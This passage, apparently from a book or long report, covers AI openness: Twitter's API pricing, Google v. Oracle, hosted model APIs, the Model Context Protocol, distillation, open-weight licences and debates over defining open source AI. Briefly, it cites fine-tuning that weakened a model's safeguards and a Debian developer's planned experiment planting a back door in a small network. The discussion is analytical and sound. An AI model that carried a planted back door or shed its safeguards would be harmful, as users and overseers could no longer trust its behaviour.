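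Two weeks later the company gave developers a week's notice that free access would end. SiliconANGLE's *Twitter is closing free access to its API starting Feb. 9* (2023) presented the change as a way to make money. Musk said he wanted to limit abuse by "scammers & opinion manipulators", according to Hendrix's *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research* (2023). The company postponed the change several times and announced its final prices at the end of March. The table combines figures from Nieman Lab, heise online and the current price list of X, as Musk later renamed Twitter.

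| Plan | Price | Posts a developer could read in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Academic, before the change | Free | 100 million |
| Basic, 2023 | $100 a month | 10,000 |
| Enterprise, 2023 | $42,000 to $210,000 a month | About 200 million at the highest price |
| Pay-per-use, 2026 | Initially 0.5 to 1.5 cents a call | At most 3 million |

The basic plan later rose to $200 a month, and the next one up cost $5,000. In 2026, X replaced both with pay-per-use pricing. Reading a post costs half a cent, so a developer who reads the monthly maximum of 3 million posts pays $15,000. That maximum is 3% of what an academic could once read for free. Duong (2026) reports in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* that the new scheme is meant for hobbyists, prototypes and applications with few users, and that commercial users still need an enterprise plan. X states on its price list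 that prices are "subject to change".

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of academics and others who study online platforms, protested the new prices in an open letter that Nieman Lab reprinted. Researchers had told the coalition that the prices put more than 250 projects at risk. The coalition also warned that the new plans would make it unfeasible to study even a group as small as the 535 members of the US Congress. Affected researchers reported their projects in a questionnaire before the change took effect, so the total reflects what they feared losing, and some may have found other ways to continue.

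A service costs its owner money every time someone uses it, unlike a copy of a program, so nobody could reasonably expect Twitter to answer unlimited requests for free indefinitely. But outsiders had no say in the price and could not get the same data elsewhere. When support for the POSIX package on OpenVMS ended, a customer could still move a standard-compliant program to another maker's machine. A Twitter developer could move to Mastodon, an open source social network that heise online says gives developers "full freedom", but most of Twitter's users stayed on Twitter.

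### What Google v. Oracle decided

Twitter could shut outsiders out because it owned the machines. Copyright law determines whether the owner of an interface can also stop a rival from building a separate product that accepts the same calls. The question reached the US Supreme Court in a dispute over Java, a programming language and platform owned by the software company Oracle.

A Java programmer who wants the larger of two numbers can write `Math.max(x, y)`. Behind that call are two kinds of code, shown here in simplified form:

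```
public static int max(int a, int b)     // declaring code
{ return (a >= b) ? a : b; }            // implementing code
```

The declaring code specifies the function's name, its inputs and its place in Java's system of categories. The implementing code does the comparison. When Google created Android, its operating system for phones, it wrote all the implementing code itself. But it copied about 11,500 lines of declaring code, from 37 of Java's 166 packages, so that Java programmers could use the calls they already knew.

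Oracle sued Google in 2010, and the Congressional Research Service's *Google v. Oracle* (2021) summarizes the rulings that followed. A trial judge held that copyright did not protect the declaring code, but an appeals court held that it did. A second jury then found that Google's copying was fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. The appeals court overturned that verdict as well. In April 2021 the Supreme Court ruled for Google by six votes to two.

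American courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair, and the majority found that all four favoured Google:

- **The nature of the work.** Declaring code is functional and bound up with ideas that copyright does not protect, such as how to divide up tasks. Much of its value comes from the time programmers have spent learning it.
- **The purpose of the copying.** Google used the code to build a new platform for smartphones, which the majority considered "transformative".
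- **The amount.** The copied lines made up 0.4% of Java's 2.86 million.
- **The effect on the market.** The jury could reasonably find that Android had not harmed the market for Java. Letting Oracle enforce its copyright would also give it "a lock limiting the future creativity of new programs".

The last point resembles Saloner's worry about lock-in, except that here the programmers would have had to start again. In dissent, Justices Thomas and Alito argued that Google had taken the central part of Java's interface for commercial gain, with "a disastrous effect" on Oracle's potential market. They also accused the majority of avoiding the main question.

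The Court had agreed to decide whether copyright covers a software interface and, if so, whether Google's use was fair. It answered only the second question, assuming "purely for argument's sake" that the interface could be protected (quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc*). A company that copies an interface in the United States therefore has a strong defence but no general right to copy it. Someone who copied an interface to compete in its owner's existing market would have a weaker case on the fourth fair-use factor than Google did. The Court also cautioned that the public benefits of copying might not always be relevant, even in cases about computer programs (U.S. Copyright Office, *Google LLC v. Oracle Am., Inc*). The dissenters nevertheless found it hard to imagine when declaring code would still be protected after this decision. European law is clearer on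 a related point, because the European Union's highest court held in 2012 that copyright does not protect a program's functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files.

The ruling would not have helped Twitterrific, because it concerned the right to imitate an interface, and the app needed access to Twitter's service.

### One request to a hosted model

AI companies sell most access to their strongest models through APIs. Suppose a lamp retailer wants a model to summarise complaints. Its program might send this to OpenAI or to a service that uses the same format:

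```
POST /v1/responses
{"model": "example-model",
 "input": "Summarise this complaint: The lamp arrived ...",
 "max_output_tokens": 200}
```

The request then passes through several stages, all of them on machines that the model's owner controls or rents.

1. The owner's server checks the retailer's key, its credit and whether it has sent too many requests. It can refuse the request at this point.
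2. Encryption protects the complaint on its way across the Internet, but the server has to decrypt it, because the model needs the text. The owner can therefore read whatever the retailer sends, including the customer's name and address if the program left them in.
3. The owner may run a filter that looks for forbidden uses, and may add instructions of its own to the text before the model receives it.
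4. The model produces its answer one token at a time. A second filter may block or cut the answer before it leaves.
5. The owner may log the request and the answer, for example to investigate abuse. The contract and the law determine how long it may keep them and whether it may train on them.
6. The owner charges for the tokens in both directions. At Moonshot AI's prices for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a complaint of 1,500 tokens costs 0.3 cents to send, and a summary of 200 tokens costs 0.2 cents to receive.

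The retailer pays half a cent and needs no special hardware, but it cannot see which filters ran or what instructions the owner added. It also cannot stop the owner from replacing the model behind the name `example-model`, so the same request may produce a different summary the next day. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, examined 98 concepts of openness from many academic fields and found that "access" to an AI model can mean either an API call or a download. They point out that only a download gives the user autonomy, privacy and freedom from relying on someone else's tools.

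### OpenAI's API and its reasons

OpenAI launched its API on 11 June 2020 with models from the GPT-3 family. Most AI products of the time did one job, such as translation. The new interface was "text in, text out", so a customer could try almost any task in English and "program" the model by showing it a few examples. The API was in private beta, so outsiders had to apply for access. By September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications.

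OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of releasing the models as open source. The income would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few besides big companies could have used them, whereas an API would make them available to smaller businesses. OpenAI could also respond to misuse more easily, because it could adjust access through an API but could not take back a released model.

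The argument about size was reasonable, but it did not justify keeping the weights private. If OpenAI had released them, other companies with large data centres could have run the models and sold access to small businesses, as hosting companies now do with open-weight models. Competition among hosts would probably have lowered the price, which would have conflicted with the first reason. When OpenAI later explained the decision to a US government agency, it quoted its arguments about income and misuse but not the one about size.

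The argument about misuse depends on the owner's power to decide who can use the service, which Twitter's developers resented. OpenAI reviewed every application before it went live, asking who would use it, how open-ended it was and how risky it was. A tool that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject was harder to get approved than one with a narrow purpose and a person checking the results. OpenAI also promised to end access for harassment, spam and other harmful uses. Because an owner can also use this power against researchers or competitors, customers have to trust its judgement about whom to cut off.

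At first, the API was the only route to GPT-3. In September 2020, OpenAI licensed the technology to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). Other customers continued to send their requests through the API, and no applicant to the beta could get the kind of access Microsoft received.

### Is OpenAI's request format an open standard?

Rival companies have good reason to accept requests in OpenAI's format, because programmers already know it, as they knew Java's calls, and many programs already use it. A customer may need to change little more than the address, key and model name to try a compatible service, such as a server running Kimi K3.1 Pro.

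The format has therefore become a de facto standard, meaning one that spread through use without a standards body's decision. It is open by Bone's 1992 test because several suppliers implement a well-known interface. It fails NIST's stricter test, which requires a specification developed through public, consensus-based forums. OpenAI can add a field to its API at any time, and its rivals then have to catch up. Unix makers complained of the same problem with AT&T's System V Interface Definition in the 1980s.

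OpenAI has partly met that objection. In October 2026 it contributed Open Responses, a specification based on its API, to a neutral body, the Agentic AI Foundation. According to the foundation, developers will be able to describe a request once and run it with different providers "with minimal translation" (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Companies can now shape the shared specification together, but OpenAI still decides what its own service accepts, so its API may come to differ from the specification.

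Even a perfect common API format would make models less interchangeable than POSIX made operating systems. A program's `read` call returned the same bytes from a file on AIX and Ultrix. Two models that accept the same request for a summary will write different summaries, and one may leave out an important detail. The format standardises only the structure of requests and responses, so a customer who changes supplier still has to test the answers again.

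### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a closer successor to the older idea of open systems. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems such as calendars, databases and stock records. As with the network standards, each product needs software for one protocol instead of a separate connector for every other product.

Suppose a shop manager asks an AI application whether the warehouse can supply 450 lamps. The exchange goes roughly as follows:

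1. The application asks the warehouse's MCP server what tools it offers. The server returns a list that includes `check_stock`, with a description of its purpose and the information it needs.
2. The application passes this description to the model along with the manager's question.
3. The model's output is a request to use `check_stock` for lamps.
4. The application sends that request to the server, which looks up the figure and returns 430.
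5. The application gives the figure to the model, which writes that the warehouse is 20 lamps short.

Only the behaviour visible from outside has to follow the standard, as in Zimmermann's 1980 definition, so neither the model nor the warehouse's software has to be open source. The warehouse can close its MCP server at any time, as Twitter did with its free API.

Anthropic's rivals adopted the protocol quickly. Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) lists OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot among the products that supported it after one year, and reports 10,000 active servers. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit home of many open source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had co-founded the fund. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft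 were also top-tier members at launch, according to DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*. By October 2026 the fund had 305 member organisations (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), including NIST, the agency that had defined open systems for federal buyers.

The foundation's board decides how to spend money and which new projects to accept, but it does not control the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's governance rules give that power to individual programmers called maintainers, and no company has a reserved seat. Anyone can propose a change to the specification. A group of core maintainers meets every two weeks to vote on proposals, and two lead maintainers can veto any decision. The lead maintainers also appoint and remove the core maintainers. Only the lead maintainers may propose changes to the governance rules, and these changes need approval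 from both two-thirds of the core maintainers and the Linux Foundation's legal entity for the project. The rules describe the lead maintainers' role as "Benevolent Dictator for Life". One of the two, David Soria Parra, works for Anthropic and helped create the protocol.

MCP thus meets the usual definition of an open standard more fully in its availability than in its process. Anyone may implement it, and the specification is available under the Apache 2.0 licence, so no company can withdraw a published version. The process is open to proposals, but two people make the final decisions, whereas the ITU's definition requires a process based on consensus. This is closer to ARPA's small circle of Internet designers than to ISO's committee, and it supports Russell's claim that open systems still depend on hierarchy. Competitors have nonetheless worked together on MCP. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly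 developed a January 2026 extension that lets tools display interactive screens inside an AI application, and the Agentic AI Foundation credits its neutral governance with making the project possible.

A small group can also make large changes quickly. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that Anthropic designed the first version mainly for an application and a server on the same computer, so the two kept a lasting connection, or session. This caused trouble for a company that ran its server on, say, ten machines, because only the machine that had opened a connection had a record of it. The version of 28 July 2026 removes sessions, so any of the ten can answer any request. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls this a break with the earlier standard. Server makers therefore need to update their servers.

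### Distillation and the limits of control

An API keeps a model's weights on its owner's machines, but a competitor can use the model's answers to train a weaker model, a technique called distillation. The competitor might send 100,000 questions to the stronger model, store the answers and fine-tune the weaker model until it gives similar ones. At half a cent per exchange, as in the retailer's example, the answers would cost $500. Distillation can transfer some of the abilities that the first company paid to develop, although it does not recover the original weights and the second model may be good only at the kinds of question it was trained on.

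OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. Twitter's 2023 rule against "substitute" services had a similar purpose. In a software licence, such a clause would break the Open Source Definition's rule against restricting fields of endeavour, as HashiCorp's did. But the definition does not apply to an API's terms, because they govern a service. *Google v. Oracle* dealt with copyright in an interface, so it does not settle disputes over what customers have agreed not to do with the outputs they receive through an API.

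In September 2026 the dispute became diplomatic when three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters notes that the practice is common and not in itself illegal (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

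Distillation can be a standard technique, as the Chinese officials maintain, and a company that uses it can still break a contract, so the two sides are partly arguing about different things. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both views can be true if distillation is the largest factor. Tighter control of APIs could slow Chinese developers considerably if distillation explains most of their progress, but would slow them less if it explains only some.

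Tighter control is hard in any case. The owner of a model can search its logs for suspicious patterns and close the accounts responsible, but a determined customer can spread questions over many accounts so that each account looks ordinary. Closing an account also stops only future requests. The owner cannot take back answers the customer has already saved, just as OpenSSL's developers cannot take back a copy that someone has downloaded.

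## Open weights and open access: downloadable AI models

The developer of an open-weight model gives away the model itself, as files of numbers that anyone can copy, whereas a competitor that distils a hosted model gets a collection of its answers. Someone who downloads these files has more control than any API customer, but still lacks much of what a programmer expects from source code.

### What a holder of the weights can do

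The lamp retailer that paid half a cent for each summary could instead download a model and run it on a machine in its own office. The customer's complaint would then stay in the building, and no outside company would log it, add instructions to it or block the answer. According to the newsletter Interconnected, anyone with enough computing power can run Kimi K3 "without interacting with its maker". The retailer loses some of this privacy if it rents the machine or pays a hosting company to run the model, because the complaint again passes through someone else's computers.

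With the weights, the retailer can also record the numbers that each layer of the model computes, whereas an API returns little more than the text of an answer. A researcher might compare one layer's numbers for a hundred angry complaints and a hundred polite ones and find a consistent difference. Adding that difference to that layer's output while the model runs may change the tone of its answers.

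Fine-tuning changes the model more permanently, often with little computation. One layer might multiply its input by a table of 8,000 × 8,000 weights, or 64 million numbers. A common method called low-rank adaptation keeps that table unchanged and adds to it the product of two much smaller tables, 8,000 × 8 and 8 × 8,000. The retailer would train only 128,000 numbers, 0.2% as many. Some API owners also let customers fine-tune a model, but the result stays on the owner's machines. Changes can also have side effects. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards, and warns that standard tests often miss this.

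Finally, the holder can keep the model unchanged, so a scientist can repeat an experiment on it next year, but its faults also remain. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in August 2025, have a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, and OpenAI cannot correct the copies people have downloaded. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also warns developers that they may have to build their own versions of the protections around its hosted models.

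### What the weights leave out

Developers of open-weight models usually don't release the training data. OpenAI describes the data for gpt-oss as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, filtered to remove harmful content. That is too vague for a newspaper to tell whether OpenAI used its articles, or for an examiner to tell whether the training data included the test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with a full recipe for the data.

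People also can't learn how a model works just by reading its weights. In the formula for the price of a flat, w = 3,000 meant that each square metre added 3,000 to the price, but a single weight in a large model rarely has a meaning anyone can state. Researchers can link some patterns of numbers to particular ideas or habits, but they can't yet explain a whole model. The developer of an AI model has no readable version to withhold, unlike a company that sells only a compiled program and keeps the source code to itself.

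Someone who downloads the weights also cannot rebuild the model. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million processor-hours on H100s, which are Nvidia processors made for AI. A company with a thousand H100s would need about 88 days to repeat that run, and it would first have to assemble the data and write the training code, because OpenAI released neither.

### How much memory a download needs

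A computer has to hold a model's weights in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. The memory needed is the number of weights times the bytes used to store each one. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes, and one with a trillion weights at one byte each needs 1,000 gigabytes. A good graphics card for games has perhaps 16 or 24 gigabytes of this memory, and an H100 has 80.

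Developers can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely. OpenAI stored most of the weights in gpt-oss at 4.25 bits, a little over half a byte. The larger model's 116.8 billion weights would take up about 62 gigabytes at that precision. Its files take up 65 gigabytes because some weights are stored more precisely.

| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold them |
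|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 14 GB | A home computer with 16 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 65 GB | One 80 GB processor |
| A model at two bytes per weight | 70 billion | 140 GB | Two 80 GB processors |
| A model at one byte per weight | 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | Thirteen 80 GB processors |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | Twenty 80 GB processors |

Willison (2026) gives the size of Kimi K3 in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. All the figures are minimums, because the text a model is processing also takes up memory.

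Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b contains 128 blocks called experts and chooses four of them per token, so about 5.1 billion weights are active at once. This saves much calculation but little memory, because the next token may need a different four.

A hobbyist can therefore run gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that its results are similar to those of o3-mini, one of the company's earlier hosted models. A small firm or a university department could afford the hardware for gpt-oss-120b. Hosting companies and large organisations can run Kimi K3 and its successor K3.1 Pro, but everyone else has to use them through an API. Hosting companies have some choice of hardware, since TechNode reports that Huawei announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own processors.

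### How "open weights" became a separate term

Developers published model weights for years before they had a name for the practice. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, and later classed it as open-weight when it called gpt-oss its "first open-weight language models since GPT-2".

Lambert starts his timeline of open-weight models with Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023, although Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved, and only for non-commercial use. Within about a week, somebody had put the files on a public file-sharing network.

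That July Meta released Llama 2 to almost everyone, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promoted the release with the words "open source drives innovation". Lambert, then at the AI company Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) that Llama 2 was "not a fully open source system". Critics complained that Meta's licence excluded some companies and banned some uses. They also complained that weights are not source code, an objection that would have applied under any licence. Heather Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in open source licences, had already proposed an "open weights definition" in June.

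The term "open weights" addresses the second complaint by naming the part that the developer has released. It was useful to governments, which were mostly concerned with that part. In October 2023 a US executive order called for a study of models with "widely available" weights. By the following summer, Kembery (2024) used "open-weight" and "closed-weight" as ordinary categories in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*. *Beyond the Binary* gives the usual reason for preferring the term, which is that "open source" often overstates how much a developer has disclosed.

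OpenAI's 2025 announcement of its gpt-oss models called them "open-weight" and used "open-sourcing" for two pieces of ordinary software released with them. But the models' name somewhat blurs this distinction, because "OSS" is the standard abbreviation for "open source software".

The newer term, "open-weight", can also be used imprecisely. Moonshot AI applied it to Kimi K3.1 Pro at the model's launch on 23 October 2026, when customers could reach the model only through an API. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, described it more exactly as "not yet open weights". Moonshot AI published the promised files twelve days later, on 4 November.

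People also disagree about how far the term extends. Lambert requires only that anyone can download and run the weights. *Beyond the Binary* also requires that users be free to modify them, which depends on the licence. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) applies the stronger label "fully open" to any model whose licence the Open Source Initiative has approved. By that rule gpt-oss is fully open, although nobody outside OpenAI can inspect its training data.

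### What the licences allow

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets people use, copy, change and redistribute the model free of charge, with important limits. One is that companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023, the month before the release, must ask Meta for a licence, which it may refuse. The clause therefore applies to a few companies that were already that large, but not to a start-up that reaches that size later.

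The second limit bars anyone from using Llama 2 or its output to improve another language model. The lamp retailer could fine-tune Llama 2 to summarise complaints, but could not use the summaries to train a rival model for the same job. The third bans a long list of uses, including warfare, the operation of critical infrastructure and the unlicensed practice of medicine.

A user who breaks these terms may lose the licence and must then delete the model, but Meta has no technical means of enforcing this. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite the ban. Starting with Llama 3.1 in 2024, Meta dropped the rule against improving other models and instead asked that the names of such models begin with "Llama". Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* still contains the 700-million-user limit.

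OpenAI released gpt-oss under a standard licence, Apache 2.0. The licence requires people who pass the model on to include the licence and mark the files they have changed. It also grants them the right to use any OpenAI patents that the model depends on. OpenAI also asks users, in a short usage policy, to obey the law. A competitor of any size may sell access to gpt-oss without telling OpenAI.

Chinese developers have moved in opposite directions. According to Alibaba Cloud's *开源模型协议条款说明*, which lists the licences of models on its service, DeepSeek released its V3 model under its own licence but later models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, under the MIT License. The MIT License is a few sentences long and requires only that copies include the copyright notice and the licence text.

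In July 2025, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 under the MIT License with one added condition, that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. The licence for Kimi K3, from which Moonshot AI trained K3.1 Pro, keeps that condition and also requires a separate agreement for companies that sell access to models.

The $20 million limit in the K3 licence applies to all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from models. A cloud company that takes in $30 million a year, including $100,000 from hosting models, is over the limit and needs an agreement with Moonshot AI before it uses K3 for "any commercial purpose", not just hosting. The lamp retailer needs no agreement, however large it is, if it only uses K3 to summarise complaints for its own staff, because the licence exempts internal use. It could also build K3 into a shopping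 assistant, since a finished product for consumers doesn't count as selling access to the model.

| | Llama 2 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Meta's own | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy | MIT | MIT wording with extra conditions |
| Who needs separate permission? | Companies with over 700 million monthly users in June 2023 | Nobody | Companies: none | Sellers of model access with over $20 million in yearly revenue |
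| What uses does it ban? | A long list, and improving other language models | Unlawful ones | None | Unlawful ones |
| Must products show the model's name? | No | No | No | Yes, very large ones |

Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The clause may be meant to let Moonshot AI charge the businesses most likely to make money from the model while giving it to everyone else. It also reduces the competition among hosts that would make open weights useful to customers without the hardware to run the model themselves.

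### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag from the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the open-weight model on an index of many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. The leading closed model at that point, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368.

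The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was further back, with a score of 323 and a lag of 177 days. Earlier models lagged by 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025) and 95 days (Kimi K3) at their release, so the gap has not closed steadily.

Other measures give similar or larger figures. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, estimates that open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, and compares the difference in ability to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. One possible reason is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to them. If so, indexes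 built from public tests make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

Raschka points out that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. His figures therefore measure how long customers wait for a downloadable equivalent of a model already on sale, and they may understate the gap between downloadable models and the laboratories' best work. The figures are also for models that need a rack of processors, so they don't measure the wait for an equivalent that fits on a home computer.

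### "Open access" in publishing and in AI

The Budapest Open Access Initiative, a declaration of February 2002, defined "open access" in academic publishing as free availability on the public internet, with permission for anyone to read, download, copy, distribute and search articles, feed them to software as data, or use them for "any other lawful purpose". Authors keep only the right to be credited and control over the integrity of their work. An article that anyone can read but nobody may reprint does not meet this definition.

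In 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, borrowed the phrase for BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. The title of their paper calls it an "open-access multilingual language model". The description distinguished BLOOM from OPT-175B, a model of about the same size that Meta had released two months earlier. Anyone could download BLOOM, but Meta gave the full weights of OPT-175B only to researchers who applied for them. Running BLOOM, however, required 352 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight.

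BigScience let anyone use BLOOM, but its licence forbade certain uses, such as giving medical advice and predicting for the police whether a person would commit a crime. Anyone who passed on the model or a modified version had to impose the same restrictions on the next user. Giving medical advice is lawful in many circumstances, so BLOOM fails the Budapest test.

Journalists and companies also use "open access" more loosely, for any service that the public can sign up to. A chatbot goes from "limited" to "open" access when its owner ends the waiting list, even though the weights stay on the owner's machines. The phrase can describe a research article free for every lawful use, a downloadable model with banned uses, or an online service that requires an account. "Open-weight" is more specific because it identifies what can be downloaded.

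### From a gradient of release to current categories

Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, tried to replace the choice between open and closed with a scale. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) has six levels:

- fully closed, with no access for outsiders;
- gradual or staged release;
- hosted access, through the developer's own website or app;
- API access;
- downloadable weights;
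- fully open.

Towards the open end, more people can study and adapt a model, while its developer has less control over what they do. Solaiman had worked on the release of GPT-2 at OpenAI, which probably explains why the second level is staged release. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, from 124 million weights to 1.5 billion, and watched for misuse between releases. However, staged release is a timetable, so a developer can combine it with any of the later levels.

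The scale also wrongly implies that each level includes the ones below it. At launch, gpt-oss could be downloaded but wasn't available through OpenAI's own API, and OpenAI said only that it might consider adding API access.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still treats openness as a spectrum. It separates hosted and API access from open-weight release and reserves "fully open" for models whose weights, code and data are all available without restrictions on use. Solaiman placed BLOOM at the fully open end in 2023, but it does not meet the report's definition because its license forbids certain uses.

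Some models fall between the categories. Lambert's example is Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much but not all of their training data. Models that are open in different ways are also hard to rank on a single scale. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has almost no conditions on its use, but its users have no list of its training data. BigScience documented BLOOM's training data in detail but restricted how people could use the model.

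## Attempts to define open source AI

A graded scale suits researchers who want to compare models, but regulators and people who maintain software collections need a yes-or-no answer. For ordinary programs, they can use the Open Source Definition of 1998, which requires source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". No part of an AI model clearly fits that description, and people disagree about whether the preferred form is the model's weights, its training data and code, or all of these.

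### Which form would a programmer modify?

The model in the earlier example estimates the price of a flat as 3,000 × area + 20,000. Suppose a clerk recorded the areas for fifty of the thousand past sales in square feet, so that a flat of 50 square metres is listed as 538. A programmer with the training data and code can find those fifty lines, convert them and retrain the model. With only the two weights, she could not trace the error to its cause. But if she just wants estimates that suit one seaside town, the weights and forty local sales are enough.

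Programmers rarely face this choice with ordinary programs. Compiling takes little time or computing power, so they go back to the source code for every change, however small. The 1998 rule could therefore be based on a single preferred form. By contrast, retraining a large model is so expensive that people who want a small change start from the weights, and only those who want a large one have a reason to start from the data.

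Developers at Debian, the volunteer project whose guidelines became the 1998 definition, argued over the question in the spring of 2025 while discussing which models they could include in their operating system. In *Proposal Alternative* (2025), Sam Hartman made the case for the weights. Training is so expensive, he argued, that even people who had the original data would not choose to start from it. He compared full fine-tuning to programming in Smalltalk, where a programmer alters a running system and saves the result. He likened low-rank adaptation, which adds small tables of numbers to an unchanged model, to the patch files that Debian's guidelines already allowed.

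Hartman added the condition that weights do not qualify if the model's developer has a better form for making changes and keeps it private. Outsiders have the same material to work from as the company if it corrects its model by fine-tuning the published weights, but not if it retrains the model on private data. The test is sensible, but outsiders often can't tell which method a company uses.

The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024) that for a neural network "the training data is the source code", because the data is how the model gets programmed. Bruce Perens, who wrote the 1998 Open Source Definition, agrees. FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025) quotes his rule that both the system's software and its training data must meet that definition.

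One Debian developer (2025) gave fuller reasons in a long message to the project's mailing list. Source code lets people change a program and see how its developers built it, but weights do not show which examples a developer chose or how it labelled them. For example, a company could train a model to praise its own products. Someone with the data could find and remove the planted examples and, at least for a smaller model, retrain it, while someone with only the weights would first have to reverse-engineer the model. Mo Zhou, who wrote Debian's main proposal, planned to make the same point with an experiment. In *withdrawing Proposal A*, Zhou (2025) promised to plant a back door in a small neural network on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer, and see how people would remove it by editing the weights.

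A third argument for requiring the training data concerns other people's licences. *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, a critic's post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, describes a toy model with 5 million weights that memorises and reproduces its training text. The training text was code under the GPL, but the model was under the much looser MIT License. If a definition ignored the data, a developer could use such a model to strip the GPL's conditions from the code. The example is extreme, because its maker designed the model to memorise, but it shows that a model's licence may not settle the rights in everything the model can produce.

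Stefano Zacchiroli, a professor of computer science who took part in the Debian debate, took a position between the two camps. Zacchiroli (2025) expected most changes to big models to start from the weights, but considered it indisputable that the most general way of modifying a model requires the full dataset and training process. Another message in the same discussion (2025) suggested that a model might be the first product with several "source codes", one for fine-tuning and another for retraining. That seems right, and it means the 1998 wording cannot settle the matter, because someone first has to choose which modifications open source should guarantee.

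### The definition of October 2024

The Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after a public consultation that began in 2022. By early December, at least 20 organisations had endorsed it, including Mozilla and the Linux company SUSE, according to *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024).

The definition applies the four freedoms of free software to AI, so anyone may use, study, modify and share a system. To make these freedoms usable, the Open Source Initiative requires three things:

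- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data and the settings used in training, under a licence the Initiative has approved;
- the parameters, such as the weights, under terms the Initiative has approved;
- "data information", which must be detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

The second item refers to "terms" because nobody yet knows whether copyright covers weights. If it does not, a developer has nothing to license but must still state explicitly that the weights are free for all to use. The first item goes further than the 1998 definition, which lets programmers use a proprietary compiler. The Initiative argues that compilers follow standards and training code does not, so outsiders could not replace missing training code with their own.

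The same requirements apply to parts of a system offered on their own, so a developer who publishes weights without the training code and data information may not call them "open source weights".

In *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Initiative sorts training data into four classes. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| Class | Example | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
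| Open | Text under a free licence | Share it |
| Public | Web pages that anyone can read | Disclose it and where to find it |
| Obtainable | A newspaper's paid archive | Disclose it and where to get it, even for a fee |
| Unshareable | Patients' records | Describe it in detail |

The duty to share open data is clearer in these answers than in the definition, which asks only for a list of the publicly available data and where to obtain it. The OSPO Alliance's slides on the definition (2025) also include "the actual dataset, when allowed". A developer who followed only the definition could link to free text without keeping a copy, and the links might stop working.

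### Why the Initiative does not require all the data

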